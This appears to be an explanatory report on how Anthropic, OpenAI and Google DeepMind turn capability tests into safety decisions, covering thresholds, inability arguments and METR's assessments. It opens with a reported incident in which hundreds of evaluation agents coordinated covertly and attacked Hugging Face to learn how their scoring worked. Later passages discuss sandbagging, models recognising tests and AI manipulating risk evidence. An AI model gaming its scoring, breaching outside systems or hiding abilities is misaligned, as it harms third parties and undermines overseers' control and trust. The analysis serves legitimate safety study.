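In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised board. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

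A timed cybersecurity task could have shown in advance that one agent could exploit a certain kind of flaw. But METR's tasks involve no other agents, so such a task would not have shown that hundreds of agents would find a way to communicate and then work together. A high score also would not have shown that agents would attack a company outside the evaluation to learn about their own scoring.

The harm that agents can do also depends on their developer's ability to notice and stop them, which a time horizon doesn't measure. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, and temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure.

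One incident can't establish how often agents behave this way. The evaluation gave the agents hacking tasks, so they may behave differently on ordinary programming tasks. Of the 1,200 agents, 700 (58%) joined the attack, but they were exchanging messages, and one agent's plan may have spread to hundreds of others. The 58% therefore shouldn't be treated as each agent's chance of joining an attack. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to know how many comparable evaluations OpenAI had run without an attack, and how often agents had tried something similar and failed.

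## How do safety policies turn these results into decisions?

AI companies have to decide whether to train or release a model before anyone knows how often it will cause incidents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are published safety policies for making these decisions. All three describe capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company intends to have stronger protections in place.

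Anthropic used to follow a fairly simple rule, set out in the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It could deploy a model if tests showed that the model's abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds. Otherwise, it first had to add stronger safeguards and check that the model didn't need further ones.

### What each threshold refers to

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework.

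| Company | The AI system... | Point of reference |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | What people can do without it |
| Anthropic | could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | A human worker |
| Anthropic | doubles the pace of AI progress, plausibly by automating research | A rate of progress |
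| Anthropic | could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | An absolute ability |
| OpenAI | gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | What people can do without it |
| OpenAI | is as useful as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every researcher | A human worker |
| OpenAI | produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | A rate of progress |
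| Google DeepMind | helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | What people can do without it |
| Google DeepMind | could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | A human worker |
| Google DeepMind | has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A rate of progress |

These misuse thresholds concern how much AI adds to what people can do, which uplift trials estimate. Most of the AI research thresholds concern whether AI could do a researcher's job or how fast the whole field is advancing. None of the thresholds is a time horizon or a benchmark score, so the companies have to argue from their test results whether a model has reached a threshold.

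Anthropic also has a misuse threshold that refers to a human worker. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model to develop a new chemical or biological weapon for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A direct test would compare teams that have the model with teams that have such a specialist, but there are too few specialists for a large trial.

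"Otherwise" here means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI similarly measures its research engineer threshold against a 2024 baseline. A fixed date makes clear whether the people in the comparison have AI, but testers can no longer easily find professionals who work as they did then. In OpenAI's small internal survey, nearly all the researchers preferred the newest model to a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. That comparison is close to the one in the threshold, but the researchers' preference doesn't measure how much more work they get done.

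Anthropic's sabotage threshold applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and it doesn't mention human performance. A company could therefore cross it by giving an existing model more access, without training a better one.

### What happened to autonomous replication?

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, treated autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a reason to require stronger safeguards. The policy specified test tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, so it used human time as a measure of autonomy.

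In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded the ARA threshold to a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner. Anthropic said it had chosen ARA partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. It no longer thought the abilities it first described required its next level of protection. In the July 2026 version of the policy, ARA appears only in the list of past changes.

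The other two companies also set no threshold for replication in these versions. Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, included one for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware, but the company later dropped it. OpenAI lists replication as a subject for research.

There are reasonable grounds for this change, because the ability to self-replicate doesn't threaten a catastrophe on its own. The Fudan experiments showed that fairly small models could copy themselves when researchers provided the hardware and permission. But success on replication tests has risen greatly since 2023, and Anthropic warned in October 2026 about small models spreading to household devices. Its sabotage threshold would not cover such a model, because nobody would be relying on it for important work. Anthropic can still discuss replication in the risk reports it publishes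 every three to six months, but its policy no longer specifies a level of replication ability that would change its plans.

### What counts as doubling the pace of progress?

Anthropic defines progress as having doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a 9-fold effective increase (3 × 3). Two such years bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when a single year brings that much.

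This is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity. Suppose AI improves only the algorithms, and computing power still grows threefold. The algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient in a year, because 3 × 27 = 81. That would have taken three years at the old pace, so algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. Anthropic (2026) clarified the wording in April because readers could have read an earlier version as meaning a doubling of productivity.

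Anthropic changed the definition again in July. Under the new definition, if AI doubles the speed of research but useful ideas have become so much harder to find that progress would otherwise have halved, the overall pace is unchanged and Anthropic would not consider the threshold met. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to capture the start of a feedback loop in which faster progress leads to still faster progress. Anthropic admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

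The July definition fits that purpose, but it leaves a gap in oversight. In the example, AI may be doing much of the research, and people may already struggle to follow it. The other condition, AI replacing all the company's researchers, would apply only much later.

### The inability argument

A company that wants to show that a model is below a threshold has usually relied on an inability argument:

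1. The test tasks are easier than the harmful act, so a model that could do the act would succeed at most of the tasks.
2. Elicitation brought out nearly the best performance the model is capable of.
3. The model did not hold back on purpose.
4. The model failed most of the tasks.
5. Therefore the model cannot do the harmful act.

Step 1 is hard to establish because it requires knowing about an act nobody has carried out. Anthropic once tried to build in a sixfold margin, so that tests would give a warning well before further scaling made a model dangerous. In 2024, it replaced this requirement with informal estimates because its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

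For step 2, METR first tries a model on a small set of development tasks to choose the scaffolding and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model on a separate, larger set and checks whether it had enough tokens to finish. In its 2024 review of its own tests, Anthropic found that some had underestimated the model because they had not let it reason in writing or make several attempts and keep the best, although Anthropic thought the underestimate was probably small.

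Step 3 concerns sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that knows it is being tested could hide an ability without making suspicious mistakes. Anthropic's policy also warns that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, they could manipulate the evidence.

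### Why failure counts for more than success

If step 1 is right, every model that can do the harmful act can also do most of the tasks, so failing them is good evidence that a model can't do the act. Passing them is only a warning that it might be able to, because many models that can do the tasks still can't do the act.

Suppose testers initially think there is a 20% chance that a model could do the act. The table shows how the model's success or failure on the tasks should change this estimate.

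| Kind of test | Capable models that fail | Incapable models that fail | Chance that the model is capable after a failure | Chance after a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test | 5% | 70% | 2% | 44% |
| Poor elicitation, or models that hold back | 40% | 70% | 13% | 33% |
| Tasks that have become too easy | 5% | 10% | 11% | 21% |

On the good test, a failure nearly rules out the dangerous capability, but a model that succeeds is still more likely to lack the capability than to have it. Poor elicitation weakens the evidence from failures more than the evidence from successes. When almost every model passes, a success barely changes the testers' estimate of whether the model is capable.

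Testing of AI research has moved towards the last row. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold at the time, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests had saturated by August, meaning models scored too well for the tests to distinguish them. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence.

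Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allows for this change in the evidence. For sabotage, the company expects that an early safety case may rely heavily on what models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects developers to add monitoring, restrictions on what models can access, and evidence about how prone models are to deceive.

### Which step does each human baseline support?

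Human baselines can support steps 1 and 4 of the inability argument, though each kind leaves something open.

| Evidence from people | Step it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Completion times for the test tasks | Step 1, that the tasks are easier than the harmful act | How long the harmful act would take a person |
| Successful human attempts under the agent's conditions | Step 4, that the model really failed | Whether the prompts and tools suited the model |
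| Experts' scores on research problems with the same budget | Step 1, for thresholds that refer to a researcher | Whether the model could choose worthwhile problems |
| Medals and contest ratings | Step 1, but weakly | How hard the human entrants tried |

Completion times are useful for step 1 only if they can be compared with the time the dangerous task would take. If a replication test takes an engineer two hours and a full replication would take a month, the test is clearly easier. Without the second figure, the two hours show how demanding the test is, but not how much easier it is than full replication.

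When a person completes a task, it shows that the task isn't broken. If nobody could complete it because the instructions left out a password, a model's failure would not be evidence that the model lacked the ability being tested. But a person's success under the same conditions doesn't show that elicitation was adequate, because a prompt that is clear to an engineer may work badly for a model.

No human baseline can show that a model performed as well as it could. To check this, testers have to examine the model's reasoning, look for unexpected failures on easy tasks, or train the model further to see whether hidden abilities appear.

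### METR's judgments of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In August 2025, METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, replicating outside human control or sabotaging its developer's work. The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR also considered near-future models. At the growth rates it later estimated, the horizon would have reached between four and nine hours after six more months, still far below a working month.

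Besides measuring the horizon, METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning (*Progress Report*, 2025). The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading. These two checks supported the parts of the argument that human completion times can't support.

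The argument still didn't fully connect the time horizon to the harm. Nobody knew how long any of the catastrophic acts would take a professional, and a 50% horizon of two hours doesn't mean a model always fails at longer tasks. If GPT-5's success rate had fallen with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.5's did in the earlier worked example, METR's curve would have given it about an 8% chance of completing a task that takes a person a month. The curve is unreliable for tasks so much longer than the ones METR tested. METR's conclusion was reasonable given how poorly agents did on messy work, but it depended on judgment about real tasks as well as on the horizon.

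By June 2026, time horizons could no longer do much to support an argument that a model was incapable of serious harm. METR did not regard its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust. Such an argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do, but METR's longest tasks were too short to find the strongest models' limits. Their results were therefore closer to a minimum, which can raise concern about a model but can't show that it is safe.

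METR has also applied this standard to developers' own arguments. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the automated research threshold. According to the newsletter thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Until early November, Anthropic told investors that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

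On 5 November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Cotra, whose METR colleagues did the study, wrote that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

METR's official position was more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR also thought the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration. Anthropic had put it at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from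 figures in the private version.

The estimates are closer than they look, because "at least 1.5" is a minimum and METR's confidence interval for the benchmark trend runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The measurement is too imprecise to determine whether Anthropic was above or below 2.

Much also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at twice the fastest pace of progress it had sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Suppose that before AI helped significantly, progress averaged 10 points a year but reached 12 a year over the fastest three model generations. A current pace of 20 points a year would be double the average but only 1.7 times the fastest pace, so Anthropic would be below the threshold.

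For the same reason, the cause of the speed-up in late 2025 matters. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role when it began. If those factors alone could have sustained a faster pace for three generations, that pace belongs in the baseline, and the later increase may fall well short of a doubling. If AI quickly became the main cause, METR's comparison with the earlier period is the right one. The policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, so METR's uncertain estimate of 80% would be enough if the doubling were established.

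Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to METR's study the day it was published. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat, he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He promised an analysis of where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

Five days later, Zinner reports, Anthropic changed its position in an amended share prospectus, saying that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

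These statements are compatible, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Anthropic's decision therefore does not confirm Cotra's reading of the present data. The company did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not publish because of Anthropic's redactions, so outsiders have little basis for judging the decision.

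Acting on expectations has a clear advantage, because a company that waits for proof of a doubling may introduce new safeguards too late for the models that caused it. Benchmark trends show the results of research that has already happened, and Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

The current policy does not require Anthropic to stop at the threshold. The company plans ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development with automated checks for threats, more systematic tests of its models' behavior, and better internal efforts to find ways around its safeguards. It presents stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. It promises to delay development in some cases, such as when it has or will soon have a highly capable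 model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

Anthropic also promises an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. The policy counts a model as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated research threshold. Anthropic's decision was about its expected progress, not Mythos 5.2, so it is unclear whether any current model triggers this promise. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

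On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in a post that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks because of concerns about the model's security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces the post.
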